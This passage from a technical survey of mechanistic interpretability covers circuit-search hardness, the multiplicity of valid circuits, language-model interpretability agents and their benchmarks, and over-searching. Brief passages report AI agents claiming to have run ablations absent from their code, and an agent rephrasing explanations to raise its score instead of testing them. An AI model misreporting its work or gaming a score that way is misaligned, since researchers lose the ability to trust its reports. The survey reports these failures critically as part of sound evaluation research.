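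The search is much more useful when the components are in a good order. If components 11 and 14 come last, four tests are enough to reduce the network to exactly those two. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to bias the search towards smaller circuits. One way to do this would be to rank components by attribution patching and remove the weakest first, though errors in attribution patching would then affect the search.

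### Why ACDC often looks successful

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of ACDC, the greedy search that removes edges one at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have some of the useful properties of ideal circuits. They reproduce the behaviour on the tested prompts and break when a particular part is removed. In their account, this is why ACDC's circuits often look convincing but contain unnecessary parts, fail on other inputs and vary with the settings.

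This interpretation is plausible, but Adolfi and colleagues did not test it. They give minimal sufficient circuits, which contain no smaller sufficient circuit, as an example of what ACDC is unlikely to find. Their hardness proof covers the version of this problem with a size limit. They list the version without a limit, which is closer to what ACDC attempts, as open. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single greedy pass is enough to find a minimal circuit when faithfulness is monotonic, so whether ACDC returns one depends on the network as well as on the algorithm's speed.

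### Whether trained networks are easier

These hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no algorithm can be both fast and correct on every network, unless widely held conjectures are false. But training a network to complete sentences is unlikely to produce one that encodes a puzzle about acquaintances, so the networks people want to explain might be much easier.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure, such as redundancy, that lets general-purpose heuristics work well, but they argue that researchers know too little about these networks to assume this. They also argue that the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise, since heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with one another. If such a structure exists, they add, researchers need to describe it precisely before they can design algorithms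 that exploit it with guarantees.

The argument from experiments is the weakest part of this reply, because a heuristic can fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the search. On the compiled network that reverses a list, ACDC went from worse than guessing to perfect when Conmy and colleagues changed the replacement activations, although the number of candidate circuits stayed the same. When Hadad and colleagues computed lower bounds for a small digit network, some circuits found by greedy search were as small as the bound allowed. To show that trained networks are hard to search, someone would have to run exact solvers on networks of increasing size and measure how the time grows.

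The smallest circuit may be easy to find in a given network even if the problem is provably hard in the worst case, but a few successes don't show that the search will be easy in the next network. Unless researchers know what made the successful cases easy, they can't tell whether a new result is the smallest circuit or just the best one the heuristic found.

### Ways around the hardness

For a single input, one option is to translate the search into *satisfiability* (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each neuron gets a variable that is true if the neuron belongs to the circuit. SAT is also NP-complete, but decades of research have produced SAT solvers that handle many large practical problems. Hadad and colleagues already use such a solver to find the smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set, which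 is another NP-complete problem. Adolfi and colleagues note that this translation is not available for circuits that must work on every input, because that problem is probably outside NP.

A researcher can also limit the question to a few components. Suppose they have found 20 heads that might back one another up and want to know whether any combination of them is essential for an input. There are 2²⁰ combinations, so about a million runs give a definite answer, however large the rest of the network is.

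The search itself is also short when a behaviour needs only a few components and the rest are irrelevant, because one can repeat the binary search, each time keeping the essential components already found. With ten essential edges among the 32,923 in GPT-2 small's detailed graph, this takes fewer than 200 tests, instead of one for every edge. If the behaviour depends on many interacting edges, the method loses most of its advantage.

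*ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for sufficient sets of neurons in networks based on maps of real brains' wiring, uses one method to locate a few necessary neurons among thousands of inert ones and another, a beam search, for behaviour spread over many neurons. The beam search works down from whole classes of cells to single neurons, and it can keep a neuron only if it has kept every larger group containing that neuron. The paper warns that this can permanently exclude a distributed circuit at the coarse stage. It therefore includes a control with randomly shuffled group labels, to separate the benefit of searching in stages from that of the biological groupings.

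### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

There may be more than one smallest circuit. In the problem that Simas studies, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set if every combination of inputs can occur, but there may be several if some combinations never occur. For instance, if two hazard sensors always agree, a controller needs only one of them, and either will do.

A circuit can have rivals even when every input has been tested, as the six-component XOR network showed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two inputs. They tested two strategies:

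- In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those with perfect accuracy. They then looked for logic gates that could describe what each neuron in the circuit computes.
- In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the network and in the formula, and checked that both gave the same output. A perfect match agreed every time.

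The first strategy yielded 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second strategy was applied to only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in a network of that depth. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count anything above 0.3 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we count only values above 0.7, it computes AND. Either reading is acceptable if the gates in later layers can also be made to fit, and each additional neuron like this multiplies the number of combinations to consider.

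These totals overstate the number of competing explanations. They count a perfect circuit at least twice if it stays perfect after a useless neuron is added. In the six-component XOR network, 16 circuits are faithful, but only five contain no smaller faithful circuit. Méloux and colleagues also count the same formula in two places as two incompatible explanations. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network, but less so for someone who only wants to know which algorithm it uses. However, the totals also omit some interpretations, because the circuit-first search covered only gates represented by single neurons.

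The ambiguity remains after allowing for this, because two different formulas passed the strictest test. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and no network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Language models might therefore have fewer explanations too, since they have to use the same components for a vast range of tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only those layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

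Keeping only the sparsest explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than an entirely different one. One could instead require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those outside the circuit, because a circuit can work on its own without being what the full network relies on.

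### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits can have different edges and still work in essentially the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word.

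They divided words into four frequency bands and added a mixture of all four as a control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the intersection over union (IoU) of their edge sets.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
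|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Repeating an ACDC search with the same kind of words changed the circuit almost as much as switching between rare and common words, so one run on each is not enough to show that the model handles them differently. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three runs for a given word-frequency band. The circuits still performed about equally well on one another's prompts.

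The different circuits also had a common core. For all models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The core included most of the heads that carry out the copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous word, and others use that information to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced these models' internal state for a prompt from one band with the state for a prompt from another, the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

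Such tests might be too weak to detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a check. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. The study's original procedure then found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

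However, the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

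Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They added the edges specific to one band to the core shared by all five conditions, and found that these edges helped on other bands nearly as much as on that band. But in every model, the reported gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, to two decimal places. The added edges may therefore have included some that several bands share, and one would expect those to help on other bands.

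The way researchers score a circuit can also hide how much it leaves out. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions scored 85 percentage points higher in accuracy under this method than in a test that kept only the selected edges. A circuit that looks complete at the level of heads may therefore be missing most of the edges it needs.

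These results are compatible with those of Méloux and colleagues, who listed every circuit in a network, whereas ACDC finds only some of them. Fifteen runs of the same greedy search might return variations on one circuit and never find a different kind. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced all the edges of each circuit at once, the model's accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and below half a percent for the other six. This rules out a separate backup that takes over when the circuit is gone, but there could still be another circuit that works only in isolation. For example, removing v₁ from the six-component XOR network destroys the behaviour, but {v₂, v₄} can still produce it without the other components.

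### What a complete search should return

For circuits, completeness means little without a limit on size, because the whole network always reproduces its own behaviour. With a limit, a complete search may return any circuit that fits, and the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues had dozens. Finding one shows that a few neurons can compute XOR, but not that the network computes it that way or that the other neurons play no part.

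Returning every circuit would be the most literal form of completeness, but the list could be far too long to read. Suppose a behaviour requires 30 jobs, and each job has its own pair of interchangeable components that can do it. There are then 2³⁰ smallest circuits, about a billion, but one sentence describes them all: the behaviour needs at least one component from each of the 30 pairs. These pairs are blocking sets, as Hadad and colleagues define them, and listing them takes 30 lines. If adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, a complete list of the smallest blocking sets is enough to determine every faithful circuit.

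Components can also be tested one at a time. Under the same assumption, a component belongs to every faithful circuit exactly when removing it alone breaks the network's behaviour, so one test is enough to check. If the behaviour remains, some faithful circuit omits that component, and searching the rest of the network will show what replaces it. When the assumption fails, as it does when components cancel each other out, this test can give the wrong answer, and only a search through combinations of components can establish that every faithful circuit includes the component.

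In large models, neither kind of list is likely to be complete. A practical alternative is to repeat the search with new prompts and a different order of removal, and report how often each edge appears. For the copying task, keeping the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points. An edge that appears in every run is a better candidate for an essential part than one that appears once. But an edge that appears only once may still contribute to the task, because several edges could perform the same function and each run could keep a different one. Removing those edges together would test this.

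## Language models as the source of hypotheses

Researchers usually write an English sentence to describe what a circuit's component does. No program could try every sentence, so they ask a language model for a few likely ones. This is quick and needs no fixed list of concepts. But nobody can prove that the model didn't miss a better sentence, whereas La Rosa and Gilpin could prove that no untried formula was better than the one they returned.

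### From one answer to a series of experiments

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the *one-shot* method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and the ones GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. Most explanations scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did.

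*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident of these explanations had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the network handled the concepts the explanations named.

Bills and colleagues raised the scores of GPT-4's explanations by asking it for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and having it revise the explanation. Interpretability agents extend this idea. An agent is a language model with tools for running experiments on the network it studies. It proposes explanations, writes new inputs to test them, measures the results and revises, until an explanation passes or the budget runs out.

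### The chance of proposing the right explanation

However good its experiments are, an agent can't confirm an explanation that it never considers. *Coverage* is the chance that the right hypothesis ever comes up. Suppose a language model has probability p of giving the right hypothesis on each draw, meaning each time we ask, and the draws are independent. The chance that k draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ᵏ

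If p is 0.01, 100 draws miss the right hypothesis 37 percent of the time.

| p | Chance that 20 draws miss | Chance that 100 draws miss | Draws needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

Real draws are not independent, because they come from the same model and usually from the same prompt and examples. If a misleading pattern in the examples leads to a wrong answer once, it will probably do so again.

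Features also differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.02 for half of a network's features and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.01, but 100 draws now miss 57 percent of the time, and more draws can never bring the miss rate below 50 percent. With more than one draw, any variation in p between features raises the average miss rate above what the formula gives for the average p.

For some features, p may be zero or close to it. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 explanations from Delphi, a widely used one-shot program, and judged that 19 of them failed. One feature responds to tokens that end in "u", but Delphi described it as detecting short substrings. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that language models struggle to spot letter patterns from a handful of examples. Seven other failures involved features that are easier to describe by the words they make the network predict. Delphi doesn't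 show those words to the language model, so asking it again probably wouldn't help.

If English can express the right explanation and that explanation would score best, a language model that fails to propose it has made a search error. These errors are harder to detect than those of beam search, because there is no optimal search to compare with. Researchers can directly measure whether the proposals include the right explanation only on networks whose workings they already know.

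An agent can improve coverage by raising p as well as by drawing more often. If an experiment rules out the tempting wrong answers and raises p from 0.01 to 0.2, 14 more draws are enough for 95 percent coverage.

### Which examples the language model sees

One-shot methods often show the language model only the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that this leads to concise, specific explanations that fit the strongest activations but miss many of the others. Drawing examples evenly from all activation strengths can produce explanations that cover more cases but are too broad to be useful.

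Their examples were also only 32 tokens long, and they acknowledge that this makes complex patterns harder to identify. In one large sparse autoencoder, 15 percent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the language model had no examples of them to work from.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's weaker activations make up more than 98 percent of the total and look much noisier than its strongest ones, but they can contain useful clues. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron in a language model that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to voyages in general and steam engines of the period. A language model shown only the strongest examples would have little reason to propose anything broader than the *Titanic*, while mid-range examples would suggest the wider theme. Other activations looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed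 that the next word was often "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Contrasting examples narrow an explanation that is too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose existing label was English negative contractions with "n't". The SAGE agent tested "won't" and "don't", and the feature didn't fire on either. It responds to the ending of "can't". More passages containing "can't" would not have exposed the mistake, because they fit both descriptions.

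*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also finds that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and uses similarity to choose more informative examples. An agent can even write its own near misses, but it has to think of the right contrast. For example, if it never considers that a feature may respond specifically to "can't", it may never test "won't".

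### A test on six published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could explain circuits that researchers had already explained by hand. The six circuits came from four language models and had between 8 and 64 components each. The circuits' tasks included completing the sentence about John and Mary, writing acronyms and keeping track of which object is in which box.

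The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received a circuit's components and 20 prompts, and studied one component at a time. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could see where a head attends and which words an internal state points towards, and it could patch activations using prompts it had written. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. A one-shot version received the results of similar experiments on ten prompts and had to answer straight away.

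The agent wrote roughly 14 to 22 hypotheses per component, many probably revisions of earlier ones. If each hypothesis had a 1 percent chance of being right, 20 independent draws would find the right one only 18 percent of the time, so a search this small works only if the language model already makes good guesses.

GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the experts, and the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot version. This scoring is lenient when a circuit has few descriptions. One circuit has only two, so a random match would be right about half the time.

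The models' memory of published work makes the results harder to interpret. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the John and Mary circuit by number and describe what each one does. GPT-5 also knew the circuit. Haklay and colleagues could easily have overlooked Claude's knowledge of it, because Claude didn't mention during its analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. For the task with boxes, Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. The value of p is probably much higher for famous circuits than for ones that nobody has explained.

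To test how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed each real experimental result with a shuffled version of it:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on the John and Mary task dropped substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the performance. Accuracy barely changed at lower values, where Claude may have relied on memory or still been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

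Some of the agent's disagreements with the experts came from problems in the published explanations. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages from the Pile and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of them. A scoring method that treats the published description as correct would penalize the agent for reporting the discrepancy.

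They therefore developed a measure that needs no published answers. Each attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change after a swap. The agent and the one-shot system both grouped heads by function. A *silhouette score* compares each head's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the groups are more distinct.

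| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
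| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

By this measure too, neither system was consistently better. Both beat random grouping, but their average runs usually did worse than the experts. The agent's best run beat the experts on three of the five tasks, which suggests that repeated runs can find groupings that a single run misses. The measure evaluates only the grouping, so a system could group the right heads together and still describe their function wrongly.

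### Evidence that revising helps

Other studies found that agents do better than one-shot methods. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested agents on hard-to-interpret sparse autoencoder features. The agents formed hypotheses, measured the features on new text and revised their explanations. These explanations predicted activations 7.7 percent more accurately than those from existing methods. An agent found that one feature, which the researchers had been unable to interpret, fires on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that many features may seem uninterpretable only because researchers have asked for an explanation in a single step.

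SAGE starts with four hypotheses about each feature. For each one, GPT-5 writes a test passage, reads the resulting activation, and then accepts, rejects, revises or retests the hypothesis. If several hypotheses remain, the final explanation can include more than one meaning. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot explanations from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, using ten features from each of four layers in three language models.

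Each explanation was scored on how often it could be used to write text that activates the feature, and on how well it predicted activations on existing text. Averaged over the 12 layers, the first score rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and the second from 0.64 to 0.71. The second gain is smaller but is better evidence that the explanations improved, because SAGE already does the first task, writing text that activates the feature, while revising.

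*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduced InterpAgent, which starts from a one-shot explanation of a feature and revises it up to four times. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then orders the hypotheses by their average rank on seven measures. A revised explanation came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

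These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because one original explanation competes with as many as four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would come first 80 percent of the time even if all five explanations were equally good. In the detailed results for one layer, the stronger models are close to this rate.

| Explanation that came first | Claude 4 Sonnet (60 features) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (200 features) | GPT-4o mini (100 features) |
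|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot original | 16.7% | 20.5% | 34% |
| First revision | 16.7% | 24.5% | 6% |
| Second revision | 21.7% | 17.5% | 18% |
| Third revision | 21.7% | 17.5% | 19% |
| Fourth revision | 23.3% | 20% | 23% |

Each explanation came first about as often as expected by chance with Claude and Gemini, but the original did better than chance with GPT-4o mini. Comparing the original directly with the final revision on new text would give a clearer answer.

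Some individual cases are more persuasive. One feature was originally explained as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions identified it as informal French. InterpAgent made an average of 13 calls to GPT-4o mini per feature and cost 34 times as much as the one-shot method, but still less than a cent per feature. A fair test of whether the experiments help would give the one-shot method 34 tries, since some of the benefit may come from having more chances to guess.

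InterpAgent can also look for features that distinguish one group of prompts from another, and the choice of groups limits what it can find. In a small transformer trained on Python code, it rediscovered two of the four neurons that researchers had linked by hand to closing quotation marks. It missed one of the others because the prompts were grouped by type of quote, and that neuron fires for both single and double quotes.

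Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did no better than Delphi. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6 percent and Delphi averaged 83.8 percent, and each had the best score on 13 features. The agent had tools for writing near misses and changing a feature's activation, but instead of using them it often rephrased its explanation to get a slightly higher score.

The studies do not necessarily conflict. Revising should help most when the first guess is unlikely to be right, and *Multi-shot AutoInterp* tested features selected for their difficulty. The circuits that Haklay and colleagues used were well known, and their one-shot system already had the results of many experiments, so an agent had less to add. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the two methods on easy and difficult features, with the same number of language model calls.

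### Comparing sources of hypotheses

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of generating hypotheses about how a language model's behaviour changed as it trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. These hypotheses do not describe what a part of a network does.

For the first source of hypotheses, one language model summarized the games and another read the summaries and suggested what had changed. The second source was single features from a sparse autoencoder. A program calculated how strongly each feature's activation was related to the stage of training, and a language model described the most promising features. For the third source, a language model grouped features with similar descriptions.

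To test a hypothesis, a language model read two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came first. It guessed both with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as significant if it improved the guesses by more than chance would explain. Three people who had developed the training environment also judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring.

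| Source | Significant hypotheses | Experts' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 |
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 |

The experts gave their highest ratings to the source that did worst on the test. Language models are good at writing plausible hypotheses, so plausibility is a poor reason to accept one.

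The test puts the summaries at a disadvantage. They tended to produce hypotheses about long-term strategy, but each sample had only 250 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a full game, and a plan that takes ten rounds may not be visible in so short a sample. The features also had an advantage because the program had already selected them for their relation to the stage of training.

Even so, the comparison shows the value of combining two kinds of search. A program can check every feature in a fixed list, and the language model then only has to describe those that stand out. The combined search can't find a behaviour that no feature represents, but it doesn't depend on a language model thinking of the behaviour first.

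Another approach is to train a model to put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first copy could therefore propose a hypothesis that wouldn't be obvious from example passages. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so the descriptions still need independent checks. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations, gave interpretability agents no clear gains.

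### Agents with recent models

To avoid memorized answers, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers from InterpBench with known circuits. It leaves out the two for the John and Mary task because an agent might remember the answer. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it, trying up to three hypotheses per component.

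HyVE correctly described the overall task for 83 percent of the circuits when using Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 63 percent with GPT-5.4. Its descriptions of individual components were less accurate, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

Khan and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble testing hypotheses than proposing them. In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from these three models almost always followed from the agent's observations. The planned tests were less reliable, and only 52 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) described a more serious problem, in which agents claim to have run ablations that don't appear in their code.

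But a hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be wrong, so these ratings don't measure coverage. Skipping the tests and accepting the first hypothesis reduced accuracy on the overall task by 3 to 14 percentage points for the three models, and skipping the initial observations reduced it by 4 to 18 points. The initial observations therefore seem to matter about as much as the later chances to revise the hypothesis.

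Researchers know the correct answers for these circuits, so they could use the circuits to measure coverage. They could record every hypothesis the agent proposes, including those it rejects, and count how often the right one appears. If it never appears, the agent needs better evidence or more varied guesses, but more guesses won't solve the problem if the agent proposes the right hypothesis and then rejects it.

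*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual task by giving an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, and asking it to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes passages, sees which features fire on them and chooses a feature. The score combines how strongly that feature fires on the concept compared with other features, how well it distinguishes the concept from similar ones, and how well it steers the model's output towards the concept.

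Across 20 concepts, Kimi K3 had the highest average score among the agents at 65.8, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 65.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 65.0. Features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents came close to the experts at distinguishing concepts, with a best score of 92.9 compared with 98.9. They were much worse at finding features that steer the output, with a best score of 31.5 compared with the experts' 57.8.

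Testing more candidates didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 tested an average of 32 features per concept and Claude Opus 5 tested 80, but their scores were nearly the same. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most passages, about 115 per concept, and scored 57.3.

A well-chosen contrasting example could be more useful than a long list of candidates. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that fired at 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which produced an activation of 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which produced 24.5. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the model rejected it and found the feature the experts had chosen.

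On Portuguese, the same model wrote sensible contrasts but misread the results, choosing a feature that fired at 3.8 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on its English translation. The search often returned the experts' feature in Claude Sonnet 5's first list of results, but the model passed over it without testing it.

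## When searching more gives worse explanations

For a given score and dataset, an optimal search always returns a formula that scores at least as high as a beam search's, but that formula isn't necessarily a better explanation. A program that compares more candidates has more chances to find one that fits the data by accident, and that candidate can score higher than the right one. Researchers call this *over-searching*.

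### Evidence from rule learning

The best-known evidence comes from *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995). Quinlan and Cameron-Jones learned classification rules from real-world data with different amounts of search. On many of the datasets, more extensive search produced less accurate rules. They ranked rules by a single score and used a beam of 512 to approximate an exhaustive search. Their warning also applies to searches with admissible bounds, because these return the same result as an exhaustive search.

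Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed *layered search*, which starts greedily and widens the search in each round until it meets a stopping criterion. The resulting rules were often more accurate than those from greedy search or a moderately wide beam.

Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, repeated the comparison with nine scores, 22 datasets and a true exhaustive search. One of the scores was precision, p/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples that a rule covers. Another was the m-estimate,

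(p + m·P/(P + N)) / (p + n + m)

where P and N are the total numbers of positive and negative examples. It treats each rule as if it had also covered m typical examples, with m set to about 22.5. A rule that covers three positive examples and no negative ones has a precision of 1, which beats the 0.90 of a rule that covers 90 and 10. If half of all examples are positive, the m-estimate gives these rules 0.56 and 0.83, so the better-supported rule wins.

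With precision as the score, a wider search improved accuracy, even though precision is easily misleading on small samples. The table shows four of the scores, with the average rule-set sizes that Janssen and Fürnkranz reported.

| Score | Accuracy with more search | Rules, greedy and exhaustive | Conditions per rule, greedy and exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Rose | 27.7 and 20.4 | 2.6 and 3.3 |
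| Odds ratio | Rose | 11.6 and 11.5 | 3.4 and 3.1 |
| m-estimate | Fell | 8.4 and 7.1 | 2.4 and 2.6 |
| Relative cost measure | Fell | 7.0 and 5.3 | 2.3 and 2.5 |

The choice of score affected accuracy more than the search width did. Average accuracy with the odds ratio stayed below 79 percent at every width, while accuracy with the relative cost measure stayed above 80 percent even after it fell.

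Janssen and Fürnkranz explain the pattern by noting that these scores are used both to evaluate finished rules and to guide the search by estimating how promising unfinished rules are. A score that guides a greedy search well may be a poor measure of finished rules, and an exhaustive search needs a score only for evaluation. Valmarska (2015) describes later work that uses a separate score for each purpose. La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search also separates the two, using bounds to choose which formulas to extend and IoU to choose the best one.

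In another experiment, the program could learn only one rule per class, which is closer to finding one formula per neuron. Exhaustive search then improved accuracy for every score except one that a program had learned. With precision as the score, accuracy rose from 64.7 to 68.6 percent.

### Why the winner is partly lucky

A formula's measured score is its true score plus an error that depends on which pictures are in the dataset. Even if the errors average zero over all formulas, the winner's error tends to be positive, because a positive error makes a formula more likely to be selected. Mozina, Demsar and colleagues (2006), in *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, identify this as the reason rule learners overrate the rules they choose.

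Suppose a neuron has no clear meaning and every formula has a true IoU of 0.020. The measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.004.

| Formulas compared | Winner's expected error, in standard deviations | Winner's expected IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.035 |
| 53,775 (a beam of width five on Broden) | 4.25 | 0.037 |
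| 1 million | 4.86 | 0.039 |
| 15.4 billion (every formula of up to three concepts) | 6.51 | 0.046 |

With the full space, luck alone lifts the neuron above 0.04, the level at which Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector.

If one formula is right and has a true IoU of 0.040, it has about an 86 percent chance of outscoring 10,000 wrong formulas, but only a 7 percent chance of outscoring 15.4 billion. However, 10,000 formulas picked at random would almost certainly leave out the right one, so a narrow search is better only if it chooses its candidates well. Language models may be able to do this. The best of 20 sentences has an expected error of only 1.87 standard deviations, so the right sentence has a good chance of scoring highest if it is among them.

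### How wide is too wide

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a formula for the largest useful beam width. (This is a different Dalal from the one who works on concept induction.) They study language models that solve problems step by step. At each step, the search extends each of k partial solutions with k possible next steps, scores the resulting n = k² candidates and keeps the best k.

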